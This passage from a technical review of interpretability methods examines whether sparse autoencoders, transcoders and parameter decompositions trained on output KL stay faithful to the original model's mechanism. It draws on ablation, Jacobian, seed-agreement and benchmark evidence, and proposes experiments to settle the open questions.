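For comparison, the paper cites an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer. The 8 to 27 per cent recovered by decomposing every layer compares well with this, although the two models differ enormously in size and the measure depends on the shape of each model's training curve. On the paper's own small model, VPD also increased cross-entropy less than transcoders of equal sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on output KL.

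The results under adversarial masks are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues started a fresh search on 128 sequences and ran it for different numbers of steps.

| Steps of search | KL from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL of roughly 8, so after 160 steps, removing only "unimportant" pieces makes the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Even a KL of 0.83 is a substantial disagreement, because it means the masked model gives likely tokens less than half the probability that the original gives them, by geometric mean.

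### How much robustness to ask for

Complete robustness would be too strict a standard. Networks often seem to store more circuits than they have neurons, and the unused circuits add a little noise to the computation. Suppose that on some input, 1,000 unused pieces each move a token's logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.1, which hardly matters. A search that removes exactly the 500 pieces that push downwards raises the logit by 5 and multiplies the token's odds by almost 150. Most people would still say the model doesn't use those pieces on that input.

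Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same $r_c$ for every sequence in the batch during evaluation, so it can't fit its masks to the noise in one input. The faults it still finds should mostly be systematic, with one combination of removals spoiling the predictions on many inputs.

This makes the result at 160 steps harder to dismiss, because a single combination of masks produced a KL near 25 across 128 sequences. However, the search had many values to adjust and may have fitted them to that batch. Applying the same masks to new text would test this. If the KL stays near 25, the decomposition has a systematic fault, but if it drops to around 1, the search was mostly fitting noise.

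Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest looking at what people will actually do with the decomposition. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter only on biology texts, while keeping its behavior on everything else the same. A mask chosen for that purpose is very unlikely to match one found by 160 steps of search, so a decomposition could fail that extreme test and still be safe for this use.

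Requiring outputs to match under swaps and ablations is sensible, but the published results don't yet show whether VPD meets that standard. Random masks are too easy a test because their effects tend to cancel, and a long search is too hard a test. The most informative masks would come from real sets of important pieces. If one set explains the prediction on a legal text and another explains the prediction on a recipe, a model with both sets in place should still give the right output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues need this property to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, and they propose that future searches target such masks. Reporting the KL for these combined sets, as the number of texts grows from two to thousands, would show how many explanations can be combined before they interfere.

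The same concern applies to circuits found by other methods. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit really affected the output, and they think this casts some doubt on subnetworks from other work. Gao and colleagues, for example, test a circuit by fixing every node outside it at its average value. This is only one of many possible ablations, and they call it an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Fixing random subsets of the outside nodes, and then searching for the worst subset, would take little compute and would show which of their circuits remain faithful.

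## Whether matching outputs preserves the mechanism

A modified model can make the same predictions as the original while passing very different activations between its layers. Suppose one layer of the original produces two numbers, and the later layers use only their sum. On some input the original produces (3, 1) and the modified model produces (0, 4). Both pairs add to 4, so the output distributions are identical and the KL divergence is zero. The squared error is $(3-0)^2 + (1-4)^2 = 18$. A component that produced (0, 0) would have a squared error of only 10, but it would change the sum from 4 to 0 and probably make the prediction worse.

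The two pairs differ along the direction $(1, -1)$. This direction is in the null space of the later layers, so it has no effect on what they compute, and training on KL alone does not limit errors along it.

These errors matter if another part of the model uses the difference between the two numbers. Suppose a neuron that is active only on computer code adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ to the logit of a closing bracket. On code, the original model adds $3 - 1 = 2$, while the modified model adds nothing because $0 - 4$ is negative. If the bracket would have a probability of 0.30 without this neuron, the original gives it 0.76 and the modified model leaves it at 0.30, a KL of about 0.45. But if this happens on one training token in a thousand, the average KL rises by only 0.00045, and if the training text contains no code, it doesn't rise at all.

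If the explanation only has to cover text like the training text, it is reasonable for a component trained on outputs to ignore the difference, because the original model also ignores it on prose.

### Simplified models on new data

People often want an explanation of a model so that they can predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) tested whether simplified versions of small transformers allow such predictions. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and scored them on closing brackets far from the matching opening brackets. They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions along which its query and key vectors vary most.

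With just four directions, the simplified model almost always matched the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original still got nearly everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centres caused the same problem. Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors mainly record coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This may be enough for easier sequences, but the original uses finer distinctions on harder ones.

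Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original model appear to generalise better than it did. Friedman and colleagues moved all of the attention to the single highest-scoring position. The simplified model agreed with the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

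They found a similar gap in models that predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent on Java and as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

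Friedman and colleagues did not train any of these simplified models to match the original's outputs. They mostly kept what varied most, which is closer to using an activation reconstruction loss, so the failures on new data are not unique to consistency losses. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but they point out that a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little variance. A KL loss is better at preserving these low-variance features if they affect the output on some of the training text.

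### Transcoders that make up for one another's errors

When several layers have their own components, training on outputs allows another kind of divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for it in their 67-million-parameter language model by replacing all four MLPs with transcoders. They trained the transcoders on the KL from the original's predictions, with 8, 16 or 32 active features in each, and varied what each one received as input:

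- With clean inputs, every transcoder receives the activation that the original model has at that layer.
- With inherited errors, every transcoder receives the modified model's own activation, which includes the mistakes of the earlier transcoders.
- In the single-layer condition, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

They then tested each set of transcoders under conditions it had not been trained on. A transcoder that computed the same function as its MLP would do about equally well in all of them. The figures below are increases in cross-entropy, in nats.

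| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with inherited errors |
| Inherited errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four together |

An increase of 2.9 to 3.5 nats means that the geometric mean of the true token's probability falls to between 3 and 6 per cent of its former value. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

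The second row is the clearest evidence that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors. Clean inputs, which the original MLPs receive, should be easier for a transcoder to handle, but these transcoders did much worse with them. They must have come to rely on the errors in their training inputs.

Two transcoders can together reproduce a model's output even though neither computes what its layer did. Suppose the original model has two layers that each double a number, so 6 becomes 12 and then 24. The first transcoder should add 6 but adds only 3, which makes 9. The second transcoder's output is added to this 9, so it has to add 15 to reach 24, whereas the original layer added 12. If it trains with the 9 as its input, it can learn to add five thirds of its input. Given the original model's 12 instead, it would add 20, for a total of 29. If it trains on the 12, it can learn to add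 1.25 times its input. Given the 9 instead, that version would add 11.25, for a total of 20.25.

Clean-input training resembles the case with (3, 1) and (0, 4). The later transcoders never read the earlier ones' outputs, so the loss mostly constrains the sum of their contributions, which can be divided among them in many ways. Ordinary error accumulation also contributes to the poor results in the first row, but the third row suggests that its contribution is small. Transcoders trained one at a time can't learn to compensate for one another. Four of their separate increases would total 0.52 to 0.76, not far below the 0.56 to 0.99 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured with all four in place.

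The paper's own method, VPD, gave an increase of about 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. It also kept the hidden activations fairly close to the original model's. Although VPD normally has no loss term for the squared error between them, that error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when training minimised it directly. By contrast, training Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs on KL had let the later activations drift far from the original's.

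The comparison still favours VPD in some ways. Bushnaq and colleagues designed both the method and the test, and used one small model. They acknowledge that VPD's random and adversarial masks expose it to patterns like those in the test, whereas each transcoder trained under only one condition. VPD was also less accurate than the best transcoders in every matched condition, which they regard as an expected consequence of faithfulness. In the single-layer test, it degraded the model roughly twice as much as transcoders trained for that test. Replacing one MLP should usually degrade the model much less than replacing four, so the stability of VPD's figures is partly a weakness.

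The compensation probably comes as much from the training conditions as from transcoders themselves. When Hu and colleagues dropped the bridging losses from their transcoder adapters, the KL under layer swaps also rose. Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence against training many components together on one final output, but not against training a single SAE that way.

### The right activations by the wrong method

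The obvious remedy is to compare activations at every layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, explains why this should help. Two sorting programs that must hold the same data in memory after every step probably use the same algorithm. Likewise, a transcoder trained to match its MLP's output can differ from the original in only one layer of nonlinear computation.

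Olah then shows that one layer is enough for the mechanisms to diverge. The original in his example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random, mostly zero inputs, a transcoder with a sparsity penalty learns almost exactly these neurons. He then made 5 per cent of the inputs copies of one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

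$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature has a strength of $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and stays off when only one of the three numbers is 1. Using it on $p$ takes one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty falls. But the original has no neuron for $p$ and treats each number separately. The transcoder has memorised something that the original did not.

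This happens only with both the repeated input and the pressure for sparsity. In Olah's tests, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. Large text collections contain many repeated passages, so the problem could also arise in language models, where it would be hard to distinguish from memorisation by the original model.

His proposed remedy is to compare derivatives. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. When the input is $p$, raising the first number by 0.1 raises only the first output in the original. In a transcoder that uses the memorised feature above, it raises the first three outputs by 0.1 each. For those three numbers the two Jacobians are

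$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs agree exactly, but the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6. Adding this difference to the loss removed the memorised feature almost entirely. Computing a full Jacobian for every input would take a lot of compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. With suitable scaling, $\|J_{\text{original}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$ equals the same squared difference on average.

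Jacobian matching has its own weaknesses. Olah found that a transcoder can exploit the objective with barely active features that have large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that help represent other features too, its Jacobian contains small side effects that a simple explanation should not reproduce. Olah asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

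His sorting argument also applies less well to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can bypass intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model with a known circuit for a Boolean function. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same result. Sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut because an early-layer feature that also writes the later layer's output counts as one active feature, while representing the second step faithfully requires another.

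### Jacobians in larger models

Comparing derivatives gives discouraging results for published transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the most active features are close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 9 per cent of one transcoder's features were neuron features, but they accounted for 64 per cent of all feature activations.

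They measured Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's when each is treated as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{transcoder}} \rangle}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|\;\|J_{\text{transcoder}}\|}.$$

At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was about the same with only the features that copy MLP neurons, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. The square of the similarity is the share of the MLP Jacobian's squared norm that a rescaled copy of the transcoder's Jacobian can account for. This share is about 9 per cent for the full transcoder and about 0.25 per cent for the remaining features.

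Part of the low score comes from sparsity. A sparse component uses a few dozen features where the MLP has 10,240 neurons, so it can't reproduce every small derivative. For comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active of the original MLP's neurons and set the others to zero. This reduced MLP matched or exceeded the transcoder's alignment in the late layers, so a score near 1 is an unreasonable expectation. The score of 0.05 is more worrying, because it suggests that most of the dictionary describes patterns in the MLP's output without capturing how small changes in the input affect it.

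Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared output agreement with reconstruction error. They trained a linear map to correct the output of the reduced MLP, using both squared error and KL. The corrected MLP had a lower KL from the original model than the transcoders did, but a higher reconstruction error. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but barely changed the KL. This fits Braun and colleagues' argument that squared error rewards structure the model doesn't use. However, the transcoders in this comparison were not tuned on KL, so the KL results are biased in favour of the reduced MLP.

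Here the replacement whose outputs matched the original's more closely also kept more of the original's computation. But the reduced MLP uses the original's own neurons, so its mechanism was close to the original's before any KL training. The result therefore does not show that KL training would move a new component towards the original's mechanism.

The Jacobian describes only small changes around observed inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they tested faithfulness under interventions only in a few case studies. In one, on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neuron features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, and no other features writing to the same place had a strong effect.

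### Agreement between training runs

If a method finds the parts that the original model uses, two runs with different random seeds should find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by matching each direction found in one run to the closest direction in the other. They then averaged the cosine similarities of these matches, which would give 1 for identical dictionaries.

| What they compared across seeds | Similarity |
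|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions that pieces read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that pieces write | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |

The figure for whole pieces is lower because, for rank-one matrices, it is the product of the similarity in what the piece reads and the similarity in what it writes. A piece that matches at 0.5 in each scores 0.25. Before training, random VPD pieces scored about 0.13 for either direction and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the whole-piece figure of 0.28 is still far above chance.

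Training locally on activations clearly does best here. The low scores for end-to-end transcoders match what Braun and colleagues found for end-to-end SAEs. VPD does slightly better than end-to-end transcoders on single directions, but even with its losses under ablation, it doesn't come close to local training.

Bushnaq and colleagues think faithfulness matters more than agreement across seeds. They suggest that a network may have many equally good descriptions, all mechanistically faithful, and that training works so well partly because so many different solutions exist. They may be right, but then a list of parts from one run can't establish that the model contains exactly those parts.

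High agreement between runs is not conclusive either, because two runs can make the same mistake when the data and the loss favour it. For example, Olah's memorised feature would probably appear in every run that included the repeated input, although the original model has no similar feature.

Local training also loses much of its apparent consistency in larger dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski used activation error to train pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 were shared, which is close to the 20,480 neurons in that MLP when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

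Different seeds give different features partly because, in one of the two training set-ups, the features that don't copy neurons stayed surprisingly close to their random starting values. Their median cosine similarity between the start and end of training was 0.48. The active features in the other set-up moved much further from their starting values.

A transcoder initialized with the directions of the original model's neurons reached the same loss faster than one with a random start, and the share of features that read a direction similar to some neuron's rose from 11 to 92 per cent. So two transcoders with similar activation error can have very different dictionaries. Squared error at one layer still leaves a lot of freedom, though less than KL at the output.

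### Replies and decisive tests

Training on outputs allows a component to work differently from the original as long as the predictions match. The best defence of this approach is that most of these differences are harmless, and that more varied training text would reduce the rest. One could test this by training components on prose alone, some on KL and some on squared error, at the same sparsity. If the KL-trained components agree with the original much less well on code than the squared-error ones do, and adding some code to the training text closes the gap, the problem was the training data. If they still do worse, the objective itself discards something the original needs.

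People who train on activations can cite Olah's argument about matching every step and the similarity of 0.81 across seeds. They still need to show that a final phase of output matching does no damage when many components are present, because Karvonen's results come from SAEs inserted one at a time. Repeating Bushnaq and colleagues' test before and after the KL phase would answer the question. If the phase only improves each transcoder's approximation, the results should improve both with clean inputs and with inherited errors. If the gap between the two conditions grows, that would mean even a short phase is training the transcoders to rely on one another's errors.

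The main objection to VPD is that its training resembled the test. Its defenders can answer that this is the purpose of the method, since people who study a model take it apart in many ways. A fairer comparison would train transcoders by randomly choosing a clean or inherited input for each layer. If these transcoders became as stable as VPD, the variety of training conditions would explain VPD's advantage. If they remained fragile, the advantage more likely comes from building the pieces out of the original model's weights.

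None of these tests suits a retrained model that people deploy in place of the original, or a surrogate, which shares no layers with the original. The relevant test for a surrogate is whether it responds to edited inputs the way the original does.

Interventions allow a more direct comparison when a method's features correspond to directions in the original model's activations. A researcher changes a feature in the modified model, makes the same change to the original's activations, and compares how the two output distributions shift. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats agreement in outputs as only a behavioural criterion, but grants that interventions give some independent evidence when researchers measure the effect in the original model. In its example, researchers manipulated transcoder features and the original model answered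 "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that the original did not show.

Suppose only the sum of two numbers matters on prose, and a feature in the modified model writes only to the second number. Raising that number by 1 raises the sum by 1 in both the modified model and the original, so this test detects no error on prose. On code, the same change reduces the difference between the numbers from 2 to 1 in the original and makes the bracket less likely, but it has no effect in the modified model because the neuron was already off. The intervention exposes the error only on inputs where the original uses the difference, so the choice of inputs matters as much here as in training.

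Whether a unique correct decomposition exists is hardest to test in a language model, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. Researchers could instead build networks with known circuits, some with only one sensible decomposition and others with several, and run each method on them with many seeds. If a method finds different parts from seed to seed in the networks with one decomposition, it is failing to find the mechanism. If its results vary only in the networks with several, Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation for their low seed agreement becomes much more plausible.

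## Whether closer agreement makes components more interpretable or useful

People who study a component's features want to describe when a feature is active, treat it as representing one concept, and predict what happens when they change it. A feature can be good for one of these purposes but bad for another. For example, a feature that is active on "Tuesday" only in football reports is easy to describe, but it misses most mentions of Tuesday, and switching it off may not change any of the model's predictions.

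Close agreement with the original model does not guarantee that a component is interpretable or useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly. The modified model would then make exactly the same predictions as the original, but nobody would learn anything from the features.

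### How researchers score features

Automated interpretability tests how well a description fits a feature. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the score measures how good those predictions are. Hu and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages, five of which activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The test covers only what activates a feature, so a description can score perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the output.

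Four of the tests in SAEBench use concepts that people chose beforehand.

| Test | What the researcher does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Picks the few features that differ most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone | The classifier's accuracy |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier on data where two things always occur together, then zeroes the features tied to the unwanted one | The share of the lost accuracy that this recovers |
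| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Trains a classifier for each class, then zeroes the features most relevant to one class | The fall in that class's accuracy, minus the average fall for the others |
| RAVEL | Gives "Paris" some of the feature values of "Tokyo" and lets the model complete sentences about Paris | The average of how well the intended fact changes and how well the other facts stay the same |

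Suppose a classifier has to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is male and every nurse is female. When tested on balanced data, it gets 62 per cent right, while a classifier trained on balanced data gets 92 per cent. If zeroing 20 gender features raises the first classifier's accuracy to 74 per cent, the SCR score is $(74-62)/(92-62) = 0.4$.

RAVEL is the only test in the table that runs the rest of the language model, so it comes closest to measuring what happens when someone changes a feature. The other three need only the SAE and stored activations.

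Some of these scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, to work out how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. He also scored new SAEs at many points during training. With 500 features zeroed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, where he knew the true features, SCR with many features zeroed was negatively correlated with the SAE's real quality. Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

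The other tests were more reliable, but they often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin compared four SAEs that differed in one setting, training each with three seeds. On sparse probing with a single feature, a different SAE scored best with each seed. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 data sets instead of five, was the most reliable test.

### Sparser features are easier to describe

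Braun and colleagues used automated interpretability to compare their downstream SAEs, which train on outputs and later activations, with local SAEs. They scored about 200 random features from each SAE. GPT-4 Turbo described each feature from the five passages that activated it most, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the description to predict how strongly the feature activated in 20 passages, also chosen from those that activated it most.

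They matched the SAEs in two ways, by L0 and by cross-entropy increase. In the table, a positive difference favours the downstream SAE.

| Layer | Matched by | L0 (local, downstream) | Cross-entropy increase (local, downstream) | Difference in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18.4, 17.9 | 0.101, 0.039 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8, 36.8 | 0.228, 0.125 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
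| 10 | L0 | 74.9, 70.2 | 0.202, 0.144 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| 2 | Cross-entropy | 73.5, 36.2 | 0.016, 0.015 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | Cross-entropy | 69.4, 36.8 | 0.145, 0.125 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | Cross-entropy | 162.7, 70.2 | 0.122, 0.144 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

Braun and colleagues found no difference in interpretability in any layer when the SAEs had equal L0, although the downstream SAEs increased cross-entropy by 29 to 61 per cent less. When the SAEs had similar cross-entropy, the downstream SAE's features scored higher for interpretability in layer 2 (p = 0.0053) and layer 6 (p = 0.0005), but not in layer 10.

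Sparsity probably explains most of this. Both layer 6 rows use the same downstream SAE, so the two local SAEs can also be compared. The one with 43 active features had features that were easier to describe, scoring about 0.11 higher than the one with 69, even though it did more damage to the predictions (0.228 nats compared with 0.145). In layer 10, the local SAEs had 75 and 163 active features and scored about the same, so sparsity may stop mattering once a few dozen features are active.

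Training on outputs therefore seems to help with descriptions only indirectly, by letting researchers use a sparser SAE without losing accuracy. This helps researchers who first set an acceptable loss and then make the SAE as sparse as possible.

The evidence is limited, though. Braun and colleagues used one SAE of each kind in each comparison, so the p-values show only that these particular SAEs differ, and another pair of seeds might give a different result. The intervals at equal L0 are also wide enough to include a difference of 0.05 in either direction.

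Testing descriptions only on strong activations also makes features look easier to describe than they are. Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapter features got detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84 when the test used the passages that activated each feature most, compared with 0.80 for ordinary MLP neurons. When they sampled evenly from all the passages that activated a feature, the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. At those scores, the judge misclassified roughly three passages in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. They did not test the neurons on evenly sampled passages, so the adapters' small advantage over neurons was shown only for strong activations. Braun and colleagues' test also used strong activations, so it could have missed a difference between their SAEs at weaker ones.

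### Concept tests give mixed results

Karvonen took ReLU and TopK SAEs of two sizes from the SAEBench collection and scored them before and after a short phase of KL training. The effect on the concept tests depended on the type of SAE.

The ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got clearly worse on SCR. The TopK SAEs changed less. Their SCR and TPP scores rose, but they did worse on RAVEL and on unlearning, which tests whether someone can remove a model's knowledge of biology without damaging the rest. Karvonen normally zeroed 20 features for SCR and TPP. When he chose the best number for each SAE, the TopK SAEs improved more, especially those with the larger dictionary, and the ReLU SAEs still got worse.

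If we set SCR and TPP aside, as Chanin recommends, the KL phase helped ReLU SAEs and, on balance, slightly hurt TopK SAEs. Karvonen suggests that the ReLU SAEs had more room to improve, because they started with larger errors and their sparsity penalty shrinks every feature's strength. Undoing the shrinkage could explain the gain on RAVEL, which passes the SAE's output to the later layers. It can't easily explain the gain on sparse probing, because the classifier learns its own weight for each feature, so scaling a feature by a constant makes little difference. The KL phase probably also changed which inputs activate the features.

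Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than SAEs trained on squared error in four tests: RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption. Absorption happens when a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one, so that a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails to activate on a few of them for no obvious reason. The RAVEL and absorption results would count against end-to-end training even if SCR and TPP were worthless. The SAEs with a short KL phase scored only slightly worse, and the drops were on SCR and TPP.

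Comparisons between SAE designs also suggest that closer agreement does not always make an SAE more useful. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but best on most of the concept tests.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen and colleagues report better results from adapting the language model instead of the SAE. They tested a TopK SAE with 64 active features in Gemma-2-2B, with and without adapters in every layer. The last column below gives the smallest difference that two single runs can reliably detect, as estimated by Chanin using a different SAE at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

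| Test | Without adapters | With adapters | Change | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.128 | 0.184 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
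| TPP, 500 features | 0.372 | 0.412 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

Only one of the seven changes is large enough, and only by 0.001. Chen and colleagues' most striking gain, from 0.400 to 0.526 on SCR with 100 features, is probably too big to be noise of this kind. But the score didn't improve with 50 features, so it's hard to say what the gain means. TPP rose at all seven sizes they tried, so the adapters may well have affected it. The noise estimates are also a little high if Chen and colleagues used the same seed for both models, since some of the noise would then cancel.

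Any gain in this table must come from the adapters before the SAE, because these tests all use activations at the SAE's own layer, which adapters in later layers can't affect. Adding adapters only after the SAE, as Chen and colleagues do with the Gemma Scope SAEs, would leave the scores unchanged, however much the predictions improved.

To the extent that the KL phase of Karvonen's fine-tuning corrects the decoder, it can similarly bring the predictions closer to the original's without making any feature easier to describe. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. In three of his four kinds of SAE, the decoder's directions changed more than the encoder's.

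### What happens when someone changes a feature

Because SAEBench's tests mostly stop at the SAE, Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which means strengthening a feature inside the model and watching the predictions. For a feature with direction $v$, they changed the activation $x$ to

$$x + \alpha\,(x \cdot v)\,v .$$

The steering test used four features, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and measured how much steering raised the likelihood of texts on each topic, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering worked better in the adapted model for all four. The extra gain was 2.50 points for Donald Trump and between 0.44 and 0.97 for the others, with almost no increase on unrelated texts. The 90 per cent intervals exclude zero, but only just for machine learning (0.86 ± 0.82). The adapters helped only slightly, and four hand-picked features are weak evidence about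 the other 18,000 or so.

The adapters also make the model more capable with the SAE inserted, raising Gemma-2-2B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 44.2 to 45.8 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the original model. This helps anyone who wants to run the model with the SAE permanently inserted, for example to block a feature, but it doesn't make the features any clearer.

Hu and colleagues provide the most detailed example of using features to change a model's behaviour. The model can write long, coherent answers with their transcoder adapters, so they could remove features and measure the effect on whole answers, whereas many studies of features look at a single token.

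They began with one answer to a competition problem. The modified model had correctly concluded that the sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". They traced what contributed to that token and found that the largest contributions came from features that promote words of hesitation. Those features depended partly on others active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and they found no features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. In this example, "Wait" seems to have had little to do with whether the answer was doubtful.

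They then searched all 229,000 adapter features with fixed rules. A feature counted as a hesitation feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, and as a template feature if at least 80 per cent of its strongest examples were at one position in the prompt's format. They found 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, together 2.4 per cent of the total.

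Removing the hesitation features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and removing the template features as well cut it to 0.5. The average answer shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Hu and colleagues also added the features to the hybrid model without adapters, which almost never produces "wait". The template features alone raised the frequency to 0.2 and the hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5, but both together raised it to 8.2.

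Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" unsurprisingly makes the word rarer, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The effects on answer length and accuracy are more informative, because the features weren't chosen for either. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks, although the answers were less than half as long. On the fourth, AIME25, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent. That benchmark has only 30 questions, which the model answered ten times each, so the drop could be chance. Chance could also have hidden a loss of two or three points on the other three.

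The effect also held in the original reasoning model. Hu and colleagues computed the selected features from the original's activations and subtracted their output from that of its MLPs. The answers again became shorter, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. However, they had to subtract the features at half strength because the original produced incoherent text at full strength, whereas in the modified model a full subtraction is exactly the same as removing the features. They suspect that the original's activations differ too much from those the features were trained on. The features therefore correspond only approximately to something that affects the original's behaviour.

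This is good evidence that components trained partly on outputs can be useful, but it doesn't show that closer agreement made them more useful. Some agreement was necessary, because studying long answers requires a model that can write them. Testing whether more agreement helps would require repeating the removal with adapters that match the original model less closely.

### An experiment that would separate agreement from sparsity

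The scores above come from a handful of mostly small models, and language models did much of the judging. A more basic problem is that few of the comparisons vary only agreement. Holding the loss fixed changes the sparsity, and comparing training methods usually changes the whole dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores depend strongly on sparsity, and they advise testing several L0 values between 20 and 200.

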